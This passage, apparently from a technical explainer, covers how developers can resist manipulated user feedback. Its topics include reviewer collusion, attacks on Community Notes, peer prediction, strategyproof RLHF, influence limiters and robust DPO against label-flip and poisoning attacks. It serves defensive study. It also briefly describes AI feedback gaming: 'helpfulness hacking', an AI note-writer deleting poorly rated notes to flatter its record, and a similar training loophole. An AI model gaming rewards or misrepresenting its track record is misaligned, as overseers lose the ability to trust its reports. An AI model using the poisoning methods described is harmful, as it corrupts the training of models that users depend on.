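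The developer can plant fake corrections to measure how often reviewers make the same mistakes. If three reviewers each accept 10% of the fakes but all three accept the same 6%, their errors are far from independent, and the developer should treat their agreement as little better than one opinion. Giving reviewers different evidence can help make their errors more independent. One might see only the correction, while another searches for sources and a third runs the code.

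### Estimating who is reliable

When reviewers disagree, a majority vote counts a careful reviewer and a careless one equally. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate how reliable each reviewer is without knowing any of the right answers.

The method estimates how often each reviewer accepts true corrections and how often they accept false ones. It starts with a guess, usually that the majority is right about every correction. It estimates each reviewer's two rates from that guess and uses them to calculate a new probability that each correction is true. It then re-estimates the rates from these probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

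In each cycle, the odds that a correction is true are

$$\text{odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \prod_j \frac{P(\text{vote}_j \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{vote}_j \mid \text{false})}$$

Suppose the method estimates that Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carl 60% of the time. Ben and Carl accept a correction and Ana rejects it. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the correction is true by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and Ana's rejection multiplies them by 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. If the odds were even at the start, they are now 0.25, so the correction has only a 20% chance of being true even though two of the three reviewers accepted it.

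This works well when reviewers make mistakes independently and most of them do better than guessing. But the method measures reliability by agreement, so a coordinated majority can defeat it. If three of five reviewers agree to accept every fake correction from a certain company, the method starts by treating those fakes as true, because the majority accepted them. It then scores the three colluders as right about every fake and the two honest reviewers as wrong, so the colluders' votes count for more in the next cycle.

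More cycles can't fix this. The votes would fit just as well if every "true" became "false" and each reviewer's accuracy record were reversed, so the method has to assume that most reviewers are usually right. On Croatian Wikipedia, where a small group of administrators controlled the site, that assumption would have favoured the wrong people. Colluders can also gain influence without a majority, because the method assumes that reviewers make errors independently and so gives colluders credit for agreement they planned. The developer therefore needs some corrections whose truth is known from another source.

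A partisan reviewer causes a subtler problem. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that a reviewer who always votes with one political side is very consistent, and so looks reliable to methods of this kind. If most reviewers are on that side, their political agreement passes for good judgement.

### Bridging and Community Notes

Bridging deals with partisanship by accepting a judgement only when people who usually disagree with each other support it. The largest working example is Community Notes on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A note is much like a user correction, but it corrects another person instead of a model. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have started similar programmes.

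X doesn't ask volunteers about their politics. It infers who tends to disagree with whom by fitting a formula to all the ratings:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\hat r_{un}$ is the predicted rating that user *u* gives to note *n*, μ is the average level of all ratings, and $i_u$ measures how generous the user is. $f_u$ is the user's viewpoint, a position on a line with zero in the middle, and $f_n$ is the note's slant. If a user and a note are on the same side, $f_u f_n$ is positive and raises the predicted rating. $i_n$ is the note's appeal after allowing for generosity and viewpoint. X's basic rule is to show a note if $i_n$ is above 0.40 and $f_n$ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

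In a simple example, every volunteer is equally generous and has a position of either −0.5 or +0.5. For each note, one can plot the ratings against the volunteers' positions and draw the best-fitting straight line. The line's slope is the note's slant. Its height at zero, minus the average level μ (about 0.17 on X), is the note's score.

| Note | "Helpful" votes at −0.5 | "Helpful" votes at +0.5 | Overall support | Score | Shown? |
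|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.83 | Yes |
| B | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.33 | No |
| C | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 70% | 0.53 | Yes |

Note C succeeds with less support than note B because its support comes from both sides. Adding another hundred supporters at −0.5 wouldn't help note B, since the line would still pass through the same two points. (The real system also pulls estimates towards zero when there are few ratings, so real scores would be lower.)

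A developer could use the same idea for complaints that a chatbot's answers are politically biased. A campaign by one side would have little effect, however many people joined it. But bridging shows only that a judgement has broad appeal, not that it is true.

#### How many kinds of disagreement?

X's formula places everyone on a single line, which mostly corresponds to left and right. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) refitted the core model to 212.9 million ratings and tested whether adding dimensions improved its predictions of ratings left out of the fitting. The second dimension reduced the error by about a quarter as much as the first, and a third dimension reduced it almost no further. The paper interprets the second dimension as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

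This dimension seems to affect which notes people see. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X showed 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement on the second dimension and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding the dimension wouldn't by itself get more of the most divisive notes published, because their scores stayed low in the two-dimensional model too. X would have to decide whether a note needs support across both divides or just one.

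Researchers disagree about whether the extra dimension is worth having. Goyal and colleagues note that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in US congressional votes, and warn that more dimensions may mostly capture noise. But Andreou and Sirivianos learned volunteers' positions from eight other topics and used them to predict ratings of notes about Covid and Ukraine, where the second dimension helped more than the first. Noise wouldn't improve predictions on new topics. It is less certain that the dimension that helped is the one they call institutional trust.

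A developer who used bridging would also have to choose which divide to bridge. Chatbot users may be divided by religion, age or views on medical caution as well as by politics, and bridging one divide offers no protection on the others.

Bridging also needs many reviewers. A note on X effectively needs ten ratings before it can succeed. Greek notes received a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X showed 7.8% of Greek notes and 10.9% of all notes. The gap in the share shown disappeared after Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings. A correction about an obscure subject or in a small language might never find ten reviewers, let alone ten with different views.

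#### Manipulating the system

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), Truong, Wu and colleagues ran X's public code on simulated ratings, with 10,750 volunteers and 20,000 notes. Because they had created the notes, they knew which ones were helpful. They then turned some of the volunteers into bad raters who marked down helpful notes.

When about 12% of volunteers always did this, without coordinating, the system showed only unhelpful notes. When the bad raters targeted only notes with one slant, the other side's notes were unaffected, but about 20% of volunteers were enough to suppress all the helpful notes on the targeted side. In more polarised simulations, 5% could be enough to suppress nearly all of them.

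X's code includes a filter that removes volunteers if fewer than two-thirds of their ratings match the system's final decisions. It is a simple relative of the Dawid-Skene method and fails for a similar reason. In simulations, the filter caught most of the consistently bad raters when they made up less than about 12% of volunteers. Above that share, they changed the decisions so much that their own ratings matched them. A group can therefore defeat this kind of check with far less than a majority. The simulated volunteers are a simplification, however, and the system suppressed 30% to 40% of helpful notes even when everyone was honest.

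Attackers can also fake the disagreement that bridging depends on. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Stanford and X, examines accounts that build up rating histories typical of opposing sides and then support the same note. In simulations with real past data, fewer than ten such ratings could push up to 10.7% of below-median notes over the threshold. That figure assumes the attacker's accounts can take any position on the line. It fell to 7% when the accounts were limited to the narrower range of positions that the study showed an attacker could reach. Both figures cover only the core formula, without X's other safeguards or the ratings a note attracts once people can see it.

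The team estimated that manipulating one note would cost about $30, nearly all of it for accounts. X now makes this much more expensive by calculating a second score from only the ratings it asked volunteers to give, and holding a note back if the two scores differ too much. If X asked a random 1% of volunteers, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of ratings into that sample.

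A developer can easily copy this defence by assigning corrections to reviewers at random. When reviewers choose which corrections to judge, a group can concentrate on the ones it cares about. With random assignment, a group with 5% of the reviewers would supply all three reviewers for only about one correction in 8,000.

Goyal and colleagues propose a further improvement: giving more influence to volunteers whose ratings track a note's quality after the formula adjusts for their viewpoint. In a test on 45 million ratings from before the 2024 US election, this method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the ordinary formula's accuracy on popular notes. It also reduced the effect of simulated attacks. But like the ordinary formula, it learns quality from the ratings, so a large enough group might still be able to redefine what counts as quality.

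#### Using bridging to train a model

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), a paper by academics and X staff, proposed "Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback". A reward model would predict how different types of volunteers would rate a draft note, and combine the predictions into an expected bridging score. Training would then push a language model towards notes with high scores, and notes that pleased only one side would earn little reward.

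In the proposal, the team also warns of feedback gaming. A model could learn to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but aren't accurate, which the team calls "helpfulness hacking", or it could settle on a bland style that offends nobody. Bridging removes the reward for partisanship, but a model can still be rewarded for fooling both sides at once. A related system called Supernotes, described in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), has a language model write several drafts and picks the one that scores best with a simulated jury of diverse raters. Volunteers found these notes more helpful than the best human ones, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out feedback gaming.

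X now uses volunteers' ratings in training. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI writer that includes a version of the Grok model trained on Community Notes data. In June 2026, the AI writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed as helpful, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings. Human volunteers still decide which notes appear.

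These results show that the AI writer has learned what volunteers approve of. They don't measure how accurate its notes are, because they rely on the same kind of rating that it trained on. Miller and colleagues also report that 42% of posts with a helpful note had only AI notes, and take this as a sign that people saw no need to write their own. People may instead lose interest in writing when an AI writes a note first, a possibility that the 2025 proposal raised.

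X sensibly guards against gaming by counting deleted notes when it decides how many more the AI writer may submit. The writer deletes notes that are getting poor ratings, which could have made its record look better than it is, but under this rule doing so gains it no extra allowance. Cursor's Composer found a similar loophole when its failed attempts dropped out of the training data.

### Rewarding honest review

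All these methods work better if reviewers try to be accurate. A developer can't simply pay them for being right, because many corrections have no known right answer. The two main solutions researchers have suggested are to compare reviewers with each other and to mix in questions whose answers the developer already knows.

#### Peer prediction

In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser showed how to reward honesty by using one person's report to predict another's. Suppose half of all corrections are true, and each reviewer who reads carefully reaches the right view 80% of the time. If Ana thinks a correction is true, the chance that Ben will accept it is

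$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

If she thinks it is false, the chance is 0.32. The developer therefore turns Ana's verdict into a forecast *p* of Ben's, using 0.68 if she accepts the correction and 0.32 if she rejects it. It then pays her according to how good the forecast was:

$$\text{payment} = 1 - (x - p)^2$$

where *x* is 1 if Ben accepts the correction and 0 if he rejects it. If Ana believes the correction is true and Ben is honest, she can expect 0.78 for saying so and 0.65 for lying. Honesty pays, although the developer never learns whether the correction was true.

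Unfortunately, Ana and Ben do better if they both accept everything without reading it. The forecast is then always 0.68 and Ben always accepts, so Ana gets 0.90 every time. Neither can gain by reading carefully while the other keeps accepting. The scheme makes honesty stable, but lazy agreement is also stable and takes less work.

Later versions make blanket agreement less profitable by subtracting the agreement that two reviewers show on unrelated items, much as kappa subtracts chance agreement. Reviewers can still coordinate on a feature that varies between corrections, such as by accepting every correction longer than 50 words. Two reviewers who secretly use the same chatbot would also be paid well, even if they had planned nothing. The developer also needs a fairly good estimate of how often corrections are true and how accurate reviewers are. Otherwise the forecasts will be wrong, and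 honest reviews may no longer earn the most.

An honest expert can lose money too. If Ana knows that a popular belief is false but expects Ben to believe it, she will earn more by accepting a correction that repeats it. Peer prediction therefore works worst on popular misconceptions, where a developer most needs reviewers who will disagree.

#### Hidden test questions

The developer can instead slip corrections with known answers into the queue. A reviewer who can't tell which ones are tests has to take them all seriously. If checking a correction costs the reviewer *c* in time and effort, a fraction *t* of the queue consists of tests, a careless reviewer fails a fraction *g* of them, and each failure costs *F* in lost pay, then careful work pays as long as

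$$c < t \times g \times F$$

Suppose the effort of checking a correction is worth 10 cents to a reviewer, 5% of corrections are tests, and a careless reviewer fails half of those. The penalty for each failure must then be at least $4 for checking to be worthwhile. Fewer tests would require a larger penalty, which would be hard on careful people who make an occasional mistake.

Unlike peer prediction and Dawid-Skene, hidden tests use information from outside the group, so they can expose a whole team of reviewers who agree on a falsehood. They also provide the planted fakes that a developer needs to measure shared errors. But a developer can learn little about any one reviewer from a few tests. A reviewer who wrongly accepts 10% of fakes still has a 12% chance of rejecting all 20 fakes in a test.

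Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. They can share the answers if a developer reuses the same tests, and tests written by staff may look different from real corrections. Once reviewers can spot the tests, *t* is effectively zero for everything else. Developers can reduce this risk by making tests from real corrections that specialists have already checked, and by replacing the tests often.

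Even perfectly disguised tests won't expose a colluder who lies only about one company's kettles, unless some of the tests are about kettles. If the developer's answer to a test is wrong, the best reviewers can also be penalized for disagreeing with it. A developer should therefore let reviewers challenge a failed test, and recheck any test that several otherwise reliable reviewers fail.

Tests are least useful where reviewers disagree about values. The developer can look up when Amundsen reached the South Pole, but not whether a chatbot should have refused a borderline request. If the developer marks one answer as correct, reviewers who want to keep their jobs will learn to give it. Their agreement will rise, but only because they are following the developer's policy.

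## How much weight one user should have

When users want different things from a model, the developer has to combine their preferences, and the method determines how far one person can move the result. Suppose five users score an answer from 0 to 10, and their true views are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7. The mean is 5.4. If the last user reports 10 instead of 7, the mean rises to 6.0, which is closer to what that user wants, so the user benefits from exaggerating. The median, or middle score, stays at 5.

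But if the same user creates two false accounts and reports 10 from each, the scores become 4, 5, 5, 6, 10, 10 and 10, and the median rises to 6. With four false accounts, the user controls five of the nine scores and can put the median anywhere.

Caps on influence share have the same weakness. In the earlier example, one person wrote 50 corrections with a weight of 20 each and had a share of 8.3%. Capping each account at 1% cuts the combined weight of those corrections from 1,000 to about 111. But if the person spreads them over ten accounts, each account stays under the cap and the person regains the full 8.3%. Caps and medians therefore work only if the developer knows which accounts belong to the same person.

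When the developer does know, a cap can help a lot. Suppose all the records bear on one question, the 50 corrections share one person's error, and everyone else wrote a single record. With the cap, errors average out as well as they would among about 2,900 people with equal weight, compared with 140 without it.

The cap should also apply within each subject, because a user who supplies a tiny share of all the data can supply nearly all the data on an obscure topic. But if only one person has corrected the model on a subject, that person's share of the corrections is 100% no matter how little weight they get. The developer then has to limit the weight itself or check the correction.

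### Gaining influence by exaggerating

A rule for combining reports is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. When each person reports a single score, taking the median is strategyproof if everyone wants the result to be as close as possible to their own view. Someone whose view is above the median can't raise it by reporting a higher score, and can only lower it by reporting a score below it.

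Training a model is harder because answers differ in many ways at once. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied a group of labellers who each compare a fixed set of answers. They assume that every answer has known features, such as length or warmth, and that a labeller's satisfaction is a weighted sum of them:

$$r_i(a) = \sum_j \theta_{ij}\,\phi_j(a)$$

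Here $\phi_j(a)$ is how much of feature *j* answer *a* has, and $\theta_{ij}$ is how much labeller *i* cares about that feature. Labellers only choose between answers, but their choices reveal how strong their preferences are. Someone who picks the warmer answer every time seems to care more about warmth than someone who picks it 70% of the time.

In one of their examples, one labeller (Dina) cares only about brevity and another (Omar) only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both labellers are honest, A wins 1.0 to 0.75. If Dina pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins, so she gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. Limiting the overall strength of the preferences each person can report wouldn't stop her. She could claim to like brevity and dislike warmth at about 0.71 each, and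 B would still win 0.53 to 0.50.

One labeller can do far more damage by overstating a preference about something that nobody cares about. The numbers below illustrate the proof with ten labellers:

| Feature | Answer A | Answer B | Who really cares about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10 | 0 | Nine labellers, with a strength of 1 each |
| Praise for Scott | 0 | 0.1 | The tenth labeller, with a strength of 1 |
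| Semicolons | 0 | 10.1 | Nobody |

If everyone is honest, A wins by 90 to 0.1. But if the tenth labeller claims to care only about semicolons, with a strength of 9, B wins with a total of 90.9. The tenth labeller gains 0.1, and the other nine lose everything they wanted. This attack works because the method accepts strengths of up to 9 and the honest labellers use only 1. A tighter limit would prevent it, but not Dina's attack.

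The semicolon attack defeats Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method for labellers with different preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to protect the least satisfied labeller, isn't strategyproof either. Ordinary preference tuning can have a similar problem. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites research showing that it can act like a Borda count, an election in which voters give more points to the options they rank higher. Voters can then help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

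### What a strategyproof rule can cost

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a strategyproof method can produce very poor results. With *k* labellers, the worst-case loss is at least

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

of the best achievable welfare, meaning the labellers' average satisfaction. That is 80% for five labellers and 99% for a hundred, and collecting more data from each labeller doesn't reduce it.

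The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes a possible answer with its own feature, so labellers can rank the answers in any order. A labeller's first choice is worth 1 to them, their second choice slightly less than 1, and the rest almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to voting rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. If at least three candidates can win and such a rule doesn't use chance, it must be a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins. Suppose ten labellers each value answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The dictator values A at 1 and B at slightly less, while the other nine value B at 1 and A at close to 0. B would give the group a total of almost 10, but the dictator gets A, which gives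 a total of about 1. A rule that can only choose between two fixed answers can avoid dictatorship, but it does badly whenever everyone wants a third.

Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't help in the worst case. Suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite, which they value at 1, and the same second choice, which they value at almost 1, and they value everything else at about 0. The lottery always picks somebody's favourite, which is worth about 1 in total, while the shared second choice would have been worth almost 10.

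This describes the worst case, and real disagreements may be milder. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies strategyproof rules that count only which side each person takes on each question. Strong and weak preferences count equally, so nobody gains by exaggerating. One such rule picks a person at random for each question and follows that person's choice. A single model can reproduce the average effect of this lottery by varying its answers.

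The team tested this rule on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the last with 2,387 annotators. In all four, the rule lost only a limited part of the best achievable welfare. Its theoretical worst case is still severe, and it arises when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. For example, most users might slightly prefer a joke that a few find deeply humiliating. On the chatbot data, both the rule and ordinary RLHF left some annotators worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

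A developer can set a minimum level of welfare for every person, which in effect gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. This lowers average welfare, and a higher minimum lowers it more. People may again have a reason to misreport, because claiming to be harmed gives them extra weight.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof when labellers always pick the answer they prefer and the training questions match the questions people ask later. Under these conditions, RLHF has the same effect as answering each question like a randomly chosen labeller. This is consistent with Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose examples involve methods that estimate how strongly people feel and then choose the single best answer. But strategyproofness protects only against false answers to questions that the developer assigned. A person's influence on a question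 is their share of the labels on it, so someone who can choose the subject and submit extra labels gains influence without lying about any preference.

### Taking the median of each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around their own impossibility result by assuming that the model can adjust each feature independently. It must be possible, for instance, to make answers warmer without making them longer. Their method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

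1. Estimate how much each labeller cares about each feature from that labeller's comparisons.
2. Work out a range of plausible values around each estimate.
3. For each feature, find the medians that are possible given those ranges.
4. Choose the model behaviour that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

If the estimates were perfect, nobody could gain by lying. Suppose Dina wants more brevity. If the median labeller also wants more, the model already gives as much as it can. If the median labeller wants less, Dina can't change that by exaggerating, because she is already on the other side of the median. Without the assumption that features are independent, she could accept a worse result on one feature to get a better result on another.

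Real estimates contain errors, which leave some room for manipulation. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, labeller *i* can gain no more than

$$C\,\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

by misreporting. Here *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons per labeller, and *C* is a constant. κᵢ is small when the labeller's comparisons cover the whole range of things the model might do. The labeller can't change κᵢ by lying, because it depends only on which answers the developer asked them to compare. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the possible gain.

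If everyone is honest, the loss of welfare is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} + C\,k\,\kappa^{*}\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour. The left-hand term comes from using the median instead of the mean, and it shrinks as labellers join. The right-hand term comes from estimation errors, and it grows with the number of labellers. To keep it roughly constant, a developer who doubles the number of labellers needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

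Estimating each rater's preferences on dozens of features suits a small team of paid annotators much better than a feedback button. Most users rate too few answers for this, and they choose which ones to rate.

For the median to approach the mean, opinions must also be spread fairly evenly around the average. If 60% of users mildly want shorter answers and 40% badly need longer ones, the median will fall on the side of shorter answers no matter how many people the developer asks. A minority with strong preferences also does badly under the voting rules.

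### Earning influence with a good record

Reputation weights give more influence to people who have been right before. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a version for unvetted users, which uses known differences in quality between models to estimate how reliable each user's choices are. The developer can then filter or weight that user's data. But this could penalise someone who notices when the weaker model is right.

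Such weights can change results considerably. When *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority judgement on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Some of the removed judgements were probably noise. But if certain groups answer inconsistently more often, perhaps because the questions are unclear to them, filtering also reduces those groups' influence.

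The influence limiter has a much firmer guarantee. Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, designed it for recommender systems, where companies might pay people to promote their products. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, they explain that it treats influence like money in an account. Each rating changes the system's prediction of whether a particular person will like an item. When that person later rates the item, the system can see whether the earlier rating made its prediction better or worse, and it credits or charges the rater. It then limits the next rating so that

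$$\text{largest possible harm} \le \frac{c}{n} + \text{net value of past ratings}$$

where *n* is the number of false accounts the system must withstand and *c* is the total damage it can accept from them.

A developer could apply this to corrections of fact. Suppose the system assigns a claim a 50% probability of being true, and a user's correction would raise that to 70%. If a reviewer later confirms the claim, the correction has reduced the squared error from 0.25 to 0.09, and the user earns 0.16. If the claim proves false, the correction has increased the squared error from 0.25 to 0.49, and the user loses 0.24. The user therefore needs a balance of at least 0.24 to make the full change.

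With *c* = 1 and *n* = 100, a newcomer starts with a balance of 0.01 and can move the probability only from 50% to 51%. If the correction is right, the balance almost doubles. After five such corrections, it is about 0.25, so the sixth can have its full effect. Repeating what others have already established adds little to the balance, because it hardly changes the prediction, so fifty accounts that submit the same true correction can't all build up a good record from it.

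#### Patient attackers

An attacker can still build up trust with correct dates and then use it to push a false claim about a drug, but the influence limiter ensures that the attacker's accounts together do at most *c* more harm than good. To do a lot of damage by this measure, an attacker must first do almost as much good.

That is reassuring only if the harm is comparable to the good, and a false drug dose can do far more harm than a few correct dates can do good. The developer could multiply losses on medical subjects by 100, so that a user with a balance of 0.25 would have very little influence on a medical claim. It could also keep a separate balance for each subject, so that being right about polar explorers gives a user no influence over medicine. Both changes would also slow down a genuine pharmacist.

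Resnick and Sami acknowledge that the limiter measures only a rating's immediate effect. An attacker might submit a rating that is harmless at first but misleads the system after more ratings arrive. Models that learn from users are also exposed to this, since an update changes the answers that people respond to next.

The credits must also come from outcomes that the attacker can't control. If fake accounts can confirm each other's corrections, the attacker can create unlimited reputation. Like other checks on a user's record, the limiter doesn't detect corrections that are true but selective, so the kettle company would build up a large balance of credits.

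#### Honest newcomers

Resnick and Sami show that the information the limiter discards from each honest rater grows with the logarithm of *n*/*c*. In the example, withstanding 10,000 false accounts instead of 100 would reduce a newcomer's starting balance to 0.0001. The newcomer would then need twelve right corrections instead of five to gain full influence. For people who submit many corrections, this is a small burden in return for the added protection. Someone who submits only one correction in their life has almost no effect under either setting.

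A better algorithm couldn't avoid this loss. In 2008 Resnick and Sami proved that any system with the same protection must, in the worst case, discard a similar amount of information from every honest rater. At first, a system can't distinguish a well-informed newcomer from a lucky guesser, so limiting the guesser means limiting the newcomer too. If attackers can create unlimited accounts, a fully protected system has to ignore everyone. Making false accounts harder to open therefore also helps honest newcomers, because the developer can set *n* lower.

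A reputation system can also mistake unusual tastes for bad faith. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) proposes a protocol for communities whose members repeatedly decide whether to interact with one another. It limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent user, and the guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups want incompatible things. The protocol would suit personal settings or memories, but when all users share one set of weights, the developer still has to choose between the groups.

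### Training on data that contains false labels

A developer can also make the training method less sensitive to bad data without changing users' weights. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) divides such methods into two broad families. One assumes a particular pattern of errors, which may be unrealistic. The other optimizes for the worst case within some limit, which tends to make it overcautious.

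Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each preference has the same chance ε of being the wrong way round, independently of the rest. If ℓ is the usual loss for a recorded preference and ℓ′ is the loss with the two answers swapped, their method, rDPO, uses

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell - \varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

On average, the effects of the wrong labels cancel and the model learns as if every label were right. The method needs the share of wrong labels, ε, to be below 50%, because at 50% the labels contain no information. Its error bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 at 10% wrong labels, 2.5 at 30% and 10 at 45%. The bound shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so a developer with 30% wrong labels needs about six times as much data as a developer with none for the same guarantee.

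Random errors are a fair model of careless clicking but a poor model of an attack. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study an attacker who can reverse any *K* preferences. The developer doesn't know which preferences were reversed, but must know an upper limit on *K*. In the simplified models they analyse, reversing a preference shifts the training signal by a fixed amount that depends on how different the two answers are. The developer can therefore calculate in advance which reversals would do the most damage.

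The Trim-K method deletes the *K* pairs with the largest potential effect, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. Its developers prove that if an attack reverses at most *K* labels, there is a limit on how far training can end up from where clean data would have taken it. Part of that distance comes from reversed labels that survive, and part from good data that the method discards. The proof assumes that the model stays within a bounded distance of its starting point.

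*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) considers a model that learns in successive rounds, as a frequently updated assistant does. It studies methods that limit how far each round can move the model. If an attacker keeps poisoning a fixed share of rounds and pushes in a consistent direction, no such method can guarantee that the model will settle on the right behaviour. The poisoned data may look the same as a real change in what users want. If the attacker poisons only a limited number of rounds, comparing consecutive updates can expose the attack and restore the guarantee.

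| Method | Corruption it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| rDPO | Random reversals at a known rate below 50% | The right loss on average, with a larger margin of error |
| Trim-K | At most *K* reversals, chosen by an attacker | A limit on the distance from clean training |
| Comparing consecutive rounds | Any amount of poison in a limited number of rounds | Convergence to the right behaviour |
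| Limiting sensitivity to noise | Bounded noise in any share of rounds, with no consistent direction | Faster convergence to the right behaviour |

#### Tests with 30% of labels reversed

Yang and colleagues compared several methods on 160,000 preference pairs from Reddit discussions and reversed 48,000 of them, or 30%. They call this a severe stress test, and don't suggest that attacks of this size are common. The table shows how far each trained model's choices were from those of a model trained on clean data, so lower numbers are better:

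| Method | No attack | Random reversals | Reversals with the largest effect | Reversals aimed at a chosen behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with a penalty for change | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO, designed for changing populations | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

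rDPO did best against random reversals, but under the targeted attack it did almost four times as badly as no defence at all, even with the correct error rate. Its correction assumes that errors fall evenly, and the attacker made sure that they didn't. Trim-K worked well when the attacker reversed exactly the pairs it deletes. The targeted attack spread its reversals more widely, so Trim-K removed only 42% of them and lost good data as well.

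Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model helped against the targeted attack, but the model also learned less from clean data. In tests with smaller attacks, this lost learning sometimes did more harm than the defence prevented. Choosing the wrong *K* also does harm. With no attack and *K* set at 48,000, Trim-K ended up 0.018 away from clean training. If *K* is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

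No method in the table is best in every case, so a developer has to decide what kind of corruption to expect. The main experiments used a simple model built on fixed text features, and full chatbots may behave differently. The scores are also averages over 5,000 prompts, so a falsehood planted on one subject could go undetected. Trim-K has a particular drawback for corrections because it treats pairs with very different answers as suspect. A user who replaces a completely wrong answer with a right one creates such a pair.

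### The lone expert who is right

The main objection to all these limits is that they also restrain users who know better than everyone else. Suppose that in the opening example the right score was 7 and the last user was the only expert. The other users reported 4, 5, 5 and 6, so the median is 5 whatever the expert reports. A rule that uses only the reports must treat an expert and a manipulator alike if they report the same thing, so no cap can stop one and let the other through.

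At least for questions of fact, the most convincing reply is that an expert can offer evidence as well as an opinion. The cap needs to apply only to unverified corrections, so an expert who cites a good source can still get full weight once a reviewer has checked it.

This reply assumes that reviewers can recognise a good argument. They may share the mistake the expert is trying to correct, or know too little to follow the evidence. Developers can send technical corrections to specialists and let users appeal, but specialists are expensive and sometimes all make the same mistake.

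Another reply is that an expert can earn influence under the limiter. This works for the retired geologist who corrects a model every week, but not for a surgeon who reports one dangerous error and never comes back.

Delaying a true correction is also usually less harmful than accepting a manipulative one, because the developer can adopt a true correction in a later update but can't easily remove a false one. This argument is weaker when the existing answer is dangerous, so developers should review reports of dangerous answers first.

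The objection also assumes that there is a right answer for the expert to know. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgements to new cases, providing evidence about what is true or good, and having the authority to decide on behalf of a wider population. It makes sense to give better informed people more weight when they provide evidence, but equal weight is easier to justify when they have authority. A linguist may know more about grammar than other users, but that doesn't entitle the linguist to decide how formal everyone's chatbot should be.

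If a developer can't check an answer but suspects that a minority knows better, it can ask people for both their own answer and a prediction of what others will say. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions Bayesian truth serum, a scheme that uses these predictions to reward honest answers when nobody can observe the truth. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. People who know that a popular belief is false often expect to be in a small minority, so their answer can earn a reward without being the majority answer. But the scheme needs several such people, and a coordinated group could distort both the answers and the predictions.

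A cap on the weight of unverified corrections mostly harms experts whom nobody can check and who have no track record or other users to back them up. Their knowledge is valuable partly because so few others share it. For example, one of the last speakers of a small language might report that a word the model uses is an insult. A developer who applies a cap will probably leave the word in, at least for a while. The developer could still look for other speakers to ask and have the model warn users that the word may be offensive, which requires much less evidence than replacing it.

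## Keeping corrections of fact from changing values

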